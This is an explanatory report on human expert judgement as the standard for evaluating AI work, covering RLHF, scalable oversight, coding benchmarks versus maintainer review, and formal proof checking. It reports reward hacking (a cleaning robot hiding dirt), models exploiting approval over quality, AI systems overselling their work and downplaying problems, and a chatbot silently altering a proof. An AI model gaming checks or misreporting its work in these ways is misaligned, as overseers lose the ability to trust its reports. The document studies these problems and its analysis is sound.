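# Human expert judgement as the basis for evaluating AI work

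## Three kinds of task and who can check them

AI systems now write reports, software, mathematical proofs and research papers, and someone has to judge whether the results are good. The oldest method is to ask an expert in the field, such as a statistician for an analysis or a mathematician for a proof. Automatic tests, scoring guides and AI models that grade other AI models are cheaper, but someone has to check that they work. The standard for that check is called the ground truth. For much AI work, developers use human expert judgement as the ground truth, and how reliable that judgement is depends on the kind of task.

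### Two uses for a verdict

A verdict on AI work can settle a decision, such as whether a hospital adopts an analysis or a company releases a new model. It can also serve as a training signal, information that steers a system in training toward some outputs and away from others.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of turning human verdicts into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, because after its initial training on internet text it only continues whatever text it receives. Next they ask people which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm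 adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, ties the scores to the choices. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so a reward model can rank two bad answers correctly, but nothing in the formula shows that both are bad.

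People judge a limited number of pairs of answers, and the reward model then scores answers that nobody has read. It learns which answers people approved of. Approval can differ from quality, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a model in training can exploit the difference. Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of a larger toolkit. It mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to measure, while for problems with a definite right answer, developers increasingly use a program to check the work, a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

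When human choices are used to train a model, random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons, but the model learns habits that the judges share, such as a preference for long answers. In a decision about a single piece of work, a random error has its full effect because there are no other judgements to offset it.

### The price of careful review

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training an AI when careful human evaluation takes too long to do for every example. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. In practice, the designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can then do well by hiding the mess under the rug. Among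 the paper's suggestions is to let the robot learn, from a small number of careful evaluations, which quick checks predict the careful verdict and when.

In that account, careful verdicts are right but too expensive to get often enough. The designers know what they want, or at least have a person to ask. Ten years later, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still lists speed as an obstacle, because AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) act faster than people can review them. It also lists the risk that agents work outside the reviewer's expertise. A larger budget pays for more hours of review, but it cannot supply a competent reviewer if there isn't one.

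### What a program, an expert and nobody can check

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal, such as a game of Go, where a program can determine who won. Others need a human signal, such as labelling images or driving "well". The third kind is beyond human scale, such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or making long-term predictions. Judgements of finished work can be sorted the same way, and one piece of work can contain all three kinds of task.

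Suppose a company asks an AI system to draft the analysis plan for a trial of a new blood-pressure drug. Such a plan fixes in advance what the trial will measure, how many patients it needs and which statistical tests will decide the outcome. The request is realistic. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, cites case studies in which language models helped produce acceptable analysis plans within 15 minutes.

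The plan has to state how many patients to enrol. Say the company wants to detect a 4-point difference in blood pressure between two groups, readings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the trial should have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For each group the standard formula gives

2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 10² / 4² ≈ 131.2

which means 132 patients, where 1.96 and 1.28 are the values that correspond to the 5% risk and the 90% chance. A program can redo this in an instant and will catch a plan that asks for 100. The check is worth having, since the same review found that language models consistently set sample sizes too low for survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients go before some event.

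People also get these calculations wrong. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, ran a randomised trial of PowerGPT, in which a language model takes a plain-language description of the study and passes the calculation to statistical software. About half of the 35 participants were statisticians. Those with PowerGPT got 94.1% of their completed sample-size calculations right, compared with 55.4% for those using textbooks, ordinary statistical software and web searches. The software described in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) splits the work of checking trial reports in a similar way. A language model matches the varied labels in the tables to standard concepts, and fixed programs do the numerical and logical checks.

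A program can confirm that 132 follows from 4 and 10, but deciding whether a 4-point difference is the right one to look for takes knowledge of the disease. So does choosing the endpoint, the outcome on which the trial succeeds or fails. Blood pressure after twelve weeks is quick to measure but only stands in for what patients care about. Counting strokes over five years measures that directly but requires a far larger and longer trial. No formula settles the choice, but a trial statistician can judge it with help from written standards such as the US Food and Drug Administration's E9 guidance on statistical principles. *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* (Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2025) used that guidance as the criteria for a language model's review of analysis plans. Experts already judge similar work. For *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, ten data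 scientists made 354 annotations of AI-written analysis plans, using a scoring guide that covered points such as the timeframe, whether the data were sufficient, and the choice of tests.

Now suppose the plan also proposes to skip long-term monitoring, because the AI system predicts that the drug will prove safe over twenty years of use. The prediction comes from patterns that nobody can follow, found across millions of patient records. A statistician can confirm little more than that the plan contains the prediction and that the prose around it is clear. Waiting would settle whether the prediction is right, but Christiano and colleagues remark that feedback on long-term outcomes is very slow to learn from. The case is so hard because the outcome is distant and the grounds for the prediction are opaque. A pharmacologist could at least examine the reasoning if it rested on a known biological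 mechanism, and anyone could wait and see if the outcome were due next week.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Independently of this distinction, tasks can be crisp or fuzzy, terms used in 2024 by Jan Leike, who has led work at OpenAI and Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places the two at the ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, has no clear test, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

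In the examples, whether a task is crisp or fuzzy does not determine how easy it is to check.

| | Crisp | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check it | The sample size of a trial | None: a program needs an explicit test |
| An expert can assess it | A proof in ordinary mathematical prose | The choice of endpoint; the quality of an essay |
| Nobody can assess it now | A twenty-year safety prediction | The long-run merits of an economic policy |

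Whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy question because nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right, yet almost everyone answers it correctly. Bowkis and colleagues use that example, and they also count writing as a fuzzy task that people can judge reliably. Everyone agrees on what would prove the twenty-year prediction right, but the company has to decide before anyone can run that test.

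Choosing an endpoint is a fuzzy task, but experts can still judge the answers, because they can agree on which are bad even when they disagree about which is best. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, a tutorial that tried the chatbot on a range of statistical jobs, reports that such jobs rarely have a single correct solution and that experienced statisticians reach different results from the same data. It still found some of the chatbot's solutions completely incorrect.

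Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard-to-supervise only when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. They find many such tasks in alignment research. A reviewer's approval of work on these tasks is not evidence that the work is correct.

### What "expert-assessable" means

A task is expert-assessable if qualified people with reasonable time and ordinary tools can judge its result correctly more often than not and without a shared bias.

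"Qualified" matters because one reader may be able to assess work that another cannot. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, an evaluation of an AI system that plans and runs clinical analyses, warns of plausible output with errors "invisible to a nonexpert reviewer". Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, designed their experiment around this difference, using tasks on which specialists succeed and unaided nonspecialists fail. "Reasonable time" rules out a check that would take a whole career or twenty years of waiting. "Ordinary tools" means roughly the tools that the comparison group in the PowerGPT trial had. An AI assistant that finds errors for the reviewer may extend what people can assess, but the verdict then depends partly on the assistant, and whether that dependence is safe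 is a separate question.

The last two conditions are that reviewers are right more often than not and that their errors are independent. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no verdict, with independent errors, their majority is right about 78% of the time, and larger panels do better still. If each reviewer is right less than half the time, adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate. Independence is the harder condition to meet. If all the reviewers make the same mistake on one task in five, no panel of any size gets above 80%.

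A reviewer doesn't need to be able to do the work in order to check it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) proposed the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could not build. Similarly, a programmer who would have missed a bug can often confirm it once somebody points to the line. Leike also gave exceptions: encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing a name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Leike claimed that the principle holds for academic research, but this is much less obvious than it is for sport, where the rules determine the winner.

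A confident verdict can also be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Agreement among experts therefore cannot by itself establish that a task is expert-assessable. That requires evidence from outside the verdicts, such as a later outcome or an error planted on purpose. Leike recommended introducing a subtle flaw into a real answer, showing reviewers either the original or the flawed version, and counting how often they find the flaw.

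The line between tasks that people can and cannot assess also shifts in practice. Leike's talk started from the observation that AI progress lets AI systems do harder tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* argues that people can still read and understand what current models produce, but that once they cannot, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". There are already signs of trouble. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws on its author's own experience with the systems, describes AI systems that oversell their work and play down its problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on those that a program cannot easily check.

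Whether human expert judgement can be the final standard for AI work therefore depends on the kind of task. For work like the choice of endpoint, it can be if the verdicts are accurate enough, and cheap enough to collect, to use for training and decisions. For work like the twenty-year prediction, taking more care over the verdicts does not help, and the company needs some other reason to rely on the prediction or has to plan the trial without it.

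## Why automatic checks still lead back to human judgement

A company could save money by having a program or another AI model, rather than a statistician, score every analysis plan. It would then need a reason to trust the scores, and that reason would need support of its own. Philosophers call this a regress, and following it back usually leads to somebody's judgement.

### The regress argument

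Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An automatic check, such as a benchmark, a set of software tests, a reward model or an AI judge (an AI model that grades the output of AI models), measures something that stands in for quality. It can give bad work a high score.
2. Nobody has good reason to rely on such a check until somebody has validated it by comparing its results with a standard that people already trust.
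3. If that standard is another automatic check, somebody has to validate it too.
4. The chain of validation must stop somewhere. An endless chain supports nothing, and neither does one that loops back on itself.
5. It can stop in only three places: a human verdict on the work, an observed outcome or a formal proof.
6. An outcome or a proof shows that the work is good only if somebody has correctly judged that this outcome, or this formal statement, is the one that matters.
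7. Every automatic check of quality therefore depends on human judgement.

Suppose an AI judge gives the plan for the blood-pressure trial 8 out of 10. To learn whether that score is reliable, the company compares the judge's scores for a few hundred old plans with the scores that statisticians gave them. To check the statisticians' scores in turn, the company can look at how the old trials turned out, but it then has to decide what counts as a trial turning out well.

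The argument concludes only that automatic checks depend on human judgement. It doesn't follow that people judge well, or that an expert has to look at every piece of work. A shop's scale depends on an inspector who once compared it with known weights, but it then weighs thousands of bags of flour without the inspector. Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. Someone could challenge step 4 by arguing that a loop can be good support, or step 6 by arguing that proofs and outcomes don't need human judgement.

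### Code that passes its tests

Software is well suited to automatic checking because a program can run the code and test what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited benchmark, consists of real programming problems from open-source projects. An AI agent changes a project's code, and a program runs the project's tests on the result.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared such tests with human verdicts. For *Research Update* (2025), its researchers had AI agents of early 2025 attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and picked one attempt per task at random. They then judged by hand whether the project could accept the change without substantial extra work, checking for five kinds of failure, including missing core functionality, thin tests and documentation below the project's standard. The agents often wrote working code that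 the project could not use as it stood. Eighteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers did the judging themselves.

METR (2026) followed with a larger study in which maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, judged the work. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three tools for Python programmers, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. The share of changes they would accept was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

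Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also had them review human-written changes to adjust for this. If, hypothetically, maintainers accepted only 70% of human changes known to be good, a 35% acceptance rate for AI changes would mean that the AI does half as well as good human work, rather than about a third as well. METR's figure of one half already includes this kind of adjustment.

The Decoder reports that many of the rejected changes passed every test but failed to fix the underlying problem, which is not a matter of taste. Others broke unrelated code or were poorly written. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the result does not show a fixed limit on what they can do. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result still shows that the tests measured less than their users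 assumed.

Tests can also reject good changes. The maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected all the others. METR defends this assumption by arguing that people had already screened the benchmark to remove tests that would reject a valid fix. In a discussion of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change rather than to accept any correct solution. If some good changes failed for that reason, the true gap between the benchmark score and the acceptance rate is smaller than 24 points.

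The score depends on tests that people screened. METR checked the score against maintainers' verdicts, which it corrected using changes that people had written. No stage relied on another program to determine whether the tests were good.

Research has no equivalent of a project's test suite, so human judgement is needed sooner. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and researchers may favour their own approach. Still, code that ran did not guarantee an acceptable answer, and recognising this took people who understood the purpose of the research.

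### What a proof checker settles

A computer can check a mathematical proof, which seems to remove the need for human judgement. The most widely used tool for this is Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with the help of the AI model Claude, is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports, and no human could read it. By the next day, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. No expert assessed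 the argument. If the regress argument required an expert to approve each piece of work, this case would refute it.

The kernel is itself software written by people, as Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton stress in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), under the heading "Who Checks the Checker?" They recall what the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", when AI-written proofs slipped false assumptions past Lean's checks. One of these proofs was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Such a flaw is serious because anything follows from a contradiction, so one false assumption in a shared library would allow a "proof" of any statement. Mathematicians can reduce the risk by running a proof through several kernels written in different languages, since two programs are unlikely to contain the same bug.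 DeMillo and Lipton reply that in the summer of 2026 at least one independent checker, Nanoda, missed the same errors. Agreement between programs, like agreement between experts on a panel, is weaker evidence when they tend to miss the same errors.

Trust in the checker therefore still depends partly on people, but only on a small, reusable piece of their work. When programmers fix a bug in the kernel, they improve the check on every later proof. DeMillo and Lipton predict that formal provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems. Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, three days after the date on their paper.

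Whether the formal statement means what people think it means is a harder problem, and better kernels do not help with it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, illustrates it with two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The code still runs, because a false statement can be well formed. Nobody could prove this one, but a different mistake can turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean will then accept a proof of the easy version.

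A Lean expert spots the zero at once, but longer statements are harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic object. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean, and a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what its version states.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's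 statement that an internal audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error in the withdrawn papers.

None of the three came with Lean code, though about 45% of the manuscripts did, by Xena's count. For the rest, readers had ordinary mathematical prose and any help they could find. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

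ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) recounts that one mathematician turned to another AI model, ChatGPT, for help. Its reply described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should circulate without a full expert audit. Only that audit or a formal proof could show whether the reply was right.

But expert attention is scarce. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

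Even the manuscripts with Lean code need a human reader. Xena found that for around 38 of 290 results, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. Someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would think Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

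In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published it both as a paper and in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two versions and found that they do not match. For example, one estimate in the paper needs control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is proved differently.

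A Lean proof can pass the check even when the written argument it was meant to formalise is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a bad proof based on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the right factorisation without saying so and produced a correct Lean proof.

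The mismatch does little harm to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI has suggested its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, because no program has checked that step.

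### The committee on the Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians had no proof that the quantum version of the theory is well defined. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced such a proof, which is half of what a Millennium Prize problem requires. The company asked a committee of five outside physicists and mathematicians to examine it.

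Lean checked the logic of the proof, which runs to about a million lines of code. The committee checked whether the definitions and the problem statement in the code were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code matched the written account. It did not try to follow the argument. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee's members told the public they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

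Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which proof checkers do not test for.

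People could still dispute what the theorem amounted to after its validity was settled. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this kind of existence proof is not enough on its own under the official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten. Such a proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but does not establish enough about what the limit is like. Jaffe was one of the five members of the committee, whose own careful reading of the description differed from Woit's. Running the code again would not settle which reading is right.

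DeMillo and Lipton think a proof is not worth having if nobody understands it. In their view, a proof becomes valuable when other people understand it and use its ideas on other problems, whereas a computer's approval carries a single bit of information. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit made a related complaint about the October release, arguing that solved problems are a proxy for the new understanding mathematicians really want. The complaint has force, but knowing only that a result is true can still be very useful. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and anyone who relies on one of them needs to know whether the hypothesis holds. DeMillo and Lipton answer that mathematicians rarely go back and remove such clauses. That may be so, but it is no reason for someone who needs the result to ignore the proof.

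So a formal proof replaces expert judgement of the argument. People still have to judge the statement, which is often far shorter than the proof, and decide whether it was worth proving. Step 6 of the regress argument still holds in mathematics, but it requires much less expert judgement than its wording might suggest.

### Waiting for the outcome

Most work has no formal proof, but much of it has consequences that people can examine later. A forecast that an event will happen by a certain date comes true or doesn't, and software runs or crashes. An expert who can't tell in January whether a business strategy is sound may find it much easier to judge in July, when some of the strategy's predictions can be checked. Outcomes also have an advantage over any panel of experts, because mistakes the experts share don't affect them.

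The most familiar difficulty is delay. The company with the twenty-year safety prediction has to decide about long-term monitoring now. Delay also multiplies, because one outcome says little about a forecaster. Suppose an AI system attaches a 90% probability to each of many events, and the company worries that such events really happen only 80% of the time. The kind of calculation that gave the trial its 132 patients per group applies here too. To have a 90% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs

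(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.28 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² = 121

forecasts that have already come due. For questions about next week's prices it can have that many within a week or so, but for twenty-year questions it would have to wait two decades.

The usual remedy is to use an earlier outcome that predicts the later one, as blood pressure predicts strokes. But this is the kind of stand-in that step 1 of the argument describes, and somebody has to check that it tracks the outcome it replaces. Doctors can do this for blood pressure because they have long records of both blood pressure and strokes. For a new kind of prediction, such records may not exist yet.

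Someone must also choose which outcome counts. A drug can prevent strokes in a trial but have bad side effects. If a chatbot keeps people talking for longer, it may be helping them or wasting their time. Even with an agreed measure, an outcome doesn't show what would have happened without the work being evaluated. A sound strategy can fail through bad luck. Randomised trials exist largely to deal with this problem, but a company cannot run one for a decision it makes only once, such as whether to enter a new market. People then have to judge how much of the result was due to the work.

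The last difficulty is that some outcomes would settle the question but are too dangerous to wait for. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, calls tasks of this kind "unsafe to verify". The note describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests directly whether it works, but if it fails badly, the patient dies. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about what happens in a human body.

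How bad the trade-off is depends on the steps between the two extremes. To train an AI system to make money, a developer could let it trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and finally ask it to raise a company's value by any legal means. Each step is more direct and riskier than the one before, but the losses at each are limited, so the developer can learn from them and carry on. The main worry in the note is that research on keeping powerful AI systems under control, covered in a later section, has no such sequence, because a developer can't release a system, watch it cause a catastrophe and then correct it.

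One of the note's readers offered the first atomic test as an older comparison. Physicists worked out beforehand whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and the army officers in charge had to take their word for it. The only direct test was the explosion itself, but the physicists could judge the question because it depended on physics they could calculate and check among themselves. Being unable to wait safely for an outcome is therefore a different problem from having no expert who can assess the work, though a task can have both. When waiting is too dangerous and experts can reason about the mechanism, their judgement is the best evidence available before the decision.

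### When the judgement itself is the standard

This report has so far treated a human verdict as evidence. A mathematician who approves a proof gives others a reason to believe it is correct, but her approval doesn't make it correct. Even if all her colleagues agreed with her, the proof could still have a gap.

Some verdicts help to determine the right answer, rather than only being evidence of it. Suppose one drug for high blood pressure prevents slightly more strokes and another leaves people less tired. A statistician can estimate both effects, but which drug is better for a given patient depends in part on how much that patient minds being tired, and no measurement could show that the patient is mistaken about minding it. Philosophers would call the patient's judgement constitutive and the mathematician's approval evidential. As a rough test, if everyone whose opinion counts could know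 all the relevant facts, think clearly and still be wrong, their verdict is only evidence.

Many real verdicts depend partly on facts that can be checked and partly on standards the judges set themselves. If a maintainer rejects a change because it doesn't fix the bug, running the program might show that the maintainer is wrong. If the reason is that the change doesn't follow the project's documentation conventions, the maintainers' decision comes close to settling the matter, since they set the conventions. METR's reviewers looked for both kinds of failure, so an acceptance rate combines mistakes with departures from project conventions. That makes it suitable for predicting whether a project will use the code, but less useful for estimating how often the code is wrong.

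The distinction affects the regress argument in two ways. When a judgement is constitutive, the chain of validation ends there, and no better instrument could replace it. But the person whose judgement counts is often not an expert. For example, the patient, not the statistician, has the final say on whether the patient is tired.

Even on matters of taste and value, a recorded preference is only evidence of what people would choose if they knew the facts. People who compare two answers from a chatbot may pick the friendlier one and change their minds when they learn that it is false. Their informed choice is a better candidate for the standard for judging the answers than the one they made in thirty seconds.

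### The coherentist objection

Step 4 of the argument rules out a chain of validation that loops back on itself. Coherentists in the theory of knowledge disagree, because they hold that beliefs can support one another without resting on a belief that needs no support. Applied to AI work, their objection is that proofs and outcomes correct human judgement as often as human judgement validates them, so the chain does not end with a human verdict.

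People had reason to trust the first thermometers, for example, because their readings roughly agreed with the human sense of hot and cold. Later, people trusted the thermometer over their senses. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer though its temperature hardly changes, and nobody now concludes that the thermometer is faulty.

Experts have been corrected in the same way. The Michelson–Morley experiment helped to overturn physicists' belief in the aether. In mathematics, DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, under which the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, so anyone who could count could show that the formula fails for some solids. Mathematicians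 had accepted a proof of the formula without noticing that it assumed a solid with no hollows or holes. They needed about a century of counterexamples and debate to arrive at a definition for which the formula holds.

Formal proofs can help show that a formal statement is correct. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly is that its system proved the statement. This is good evidence because a mistake in the definitions would often make the theorem false, and a false theorem has no proof.

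Some invented numbers show how strong such evidence is. Suppose a reader thinks it 70% likely that a formal statement is right, that a correct statement has a 90% chance of getting a proof, and that a mistaken one has a 30% chance. Once a proof arrives, the probability that the statement is right rises to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

If the most likely mistake is that the statement is too weak, a proof gives the reader no extra confidence that the statement is right. A weaker statement is at least as easy to prove, so the 30% becomes 90% or more. The statement of OpenAI's first formal theorem for Yang–Mills theory was too weak. Its proof was valid and could not have revealed the weakness. The committee found it by comparing the statement with what physicists mean by the theory.

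The objection defeats the strong version of the regress argument, in which human verdicts are a foundation that nothing can overrule. A proof, an experiment or other people can overrule any single verdict. Step 4 is also too strict, because a loop can give real support when its parts can fail independently. The thermometer's readings could have conflicted with people's senses everywhere, and then nobody would have trusted it.

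If a benchmark, a reward model and an AI judge agree with one another, but none of them has been checked against human purposes or outcomes that people care about, they may all be measuring the same wrong thing, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Somewhere in the process, a person has to be in a position to notice that a theorem is too weak, that code passes its tests without fixing the bug, or that a chatbot is only keeping people busy. That person need not be infallible or inspect every piece of work.

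The argument also doesn't show that such a person is available. Checking about 5,600 lines of definitions is far less work than reading the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but it still requires someone who knows the subject. The definitions include those of the sporadic groups, 26 cases that fit no general pattern. The Xena post says its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully.

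## When expert verdicts are reliable

Evaluators usually rely on an expert to notice a weak theorem or an unfixed bug, but an expert's title does not show that their verdicts are right. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared the judgements of doctors, forecasters and other professionals with what later happened, and found that accuracy depends heavily on the task.

### Where experts learn to be right

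The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who settled on a good plan within seconds because the fire resembled others they had fought. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, had studied the mistakes people make when they trust their intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert can see are reliably connected to what happens next, and the expert must have practiced in it for a long time with prompt and clear feedback.

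A regular environment can still involve luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable and each hand is over in minutes, so the player can still learn from experience. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing between patients, and so spread the disease. People who grade AI work can have a milder version of this problem. If a company uses only the analysis plans that its statisticians approve, nobody finds out whether the rejected plans would have worked. Kahneman and Klein add that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure of themselves in irregular environments too.

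James Shanteau's *Competence in Experts* (1992) sorted professions by how well their members had done in earlier studies. Weather forecasters, chess masters, livestock judges and accountants did well. Clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers did badly, and nurses, physicians and auditors did well in some studies and badly in others. The groups that did well tended to judge things rather than human behaviour. Their problems recurred, could be split into parts, and came with feedback.

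Political forecasting has almost none of these features. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Each question was more or less unique, the answer often came years later, and forecasters who had been wrong could usually find a reason why their prediction had nearly come true.

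Simple rules also do well in medicine and psychology. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared a clinician's overall impression with a formula using a few recorded facts to predict, for example, whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did at least as well in all but one. William Grove and colleagues (2000), in a meta-analysis of 136 such studies, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were often just as good, but substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

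One reason formulas can be more accurate than clinicians is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a clinician may not. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, and for most of them the formula was more accurate than the psychologist. It reproduced the psychologist's biases but not their day-to-day inconsistency.

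These results undermine verdicts that rest on a single overall impression, without written reasons or separate judgements on the parts. They do not mean that a formula should grade AI work. A formula needs many similar past cases with known outcomes, and an unusual research report has none. Meehl also allowed for facts that no formula includes. For example, a rule that predicts a weekly trip to the cinema should be overridden when the person has just broken a leg.

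### A statistician's verdict on the trial plan

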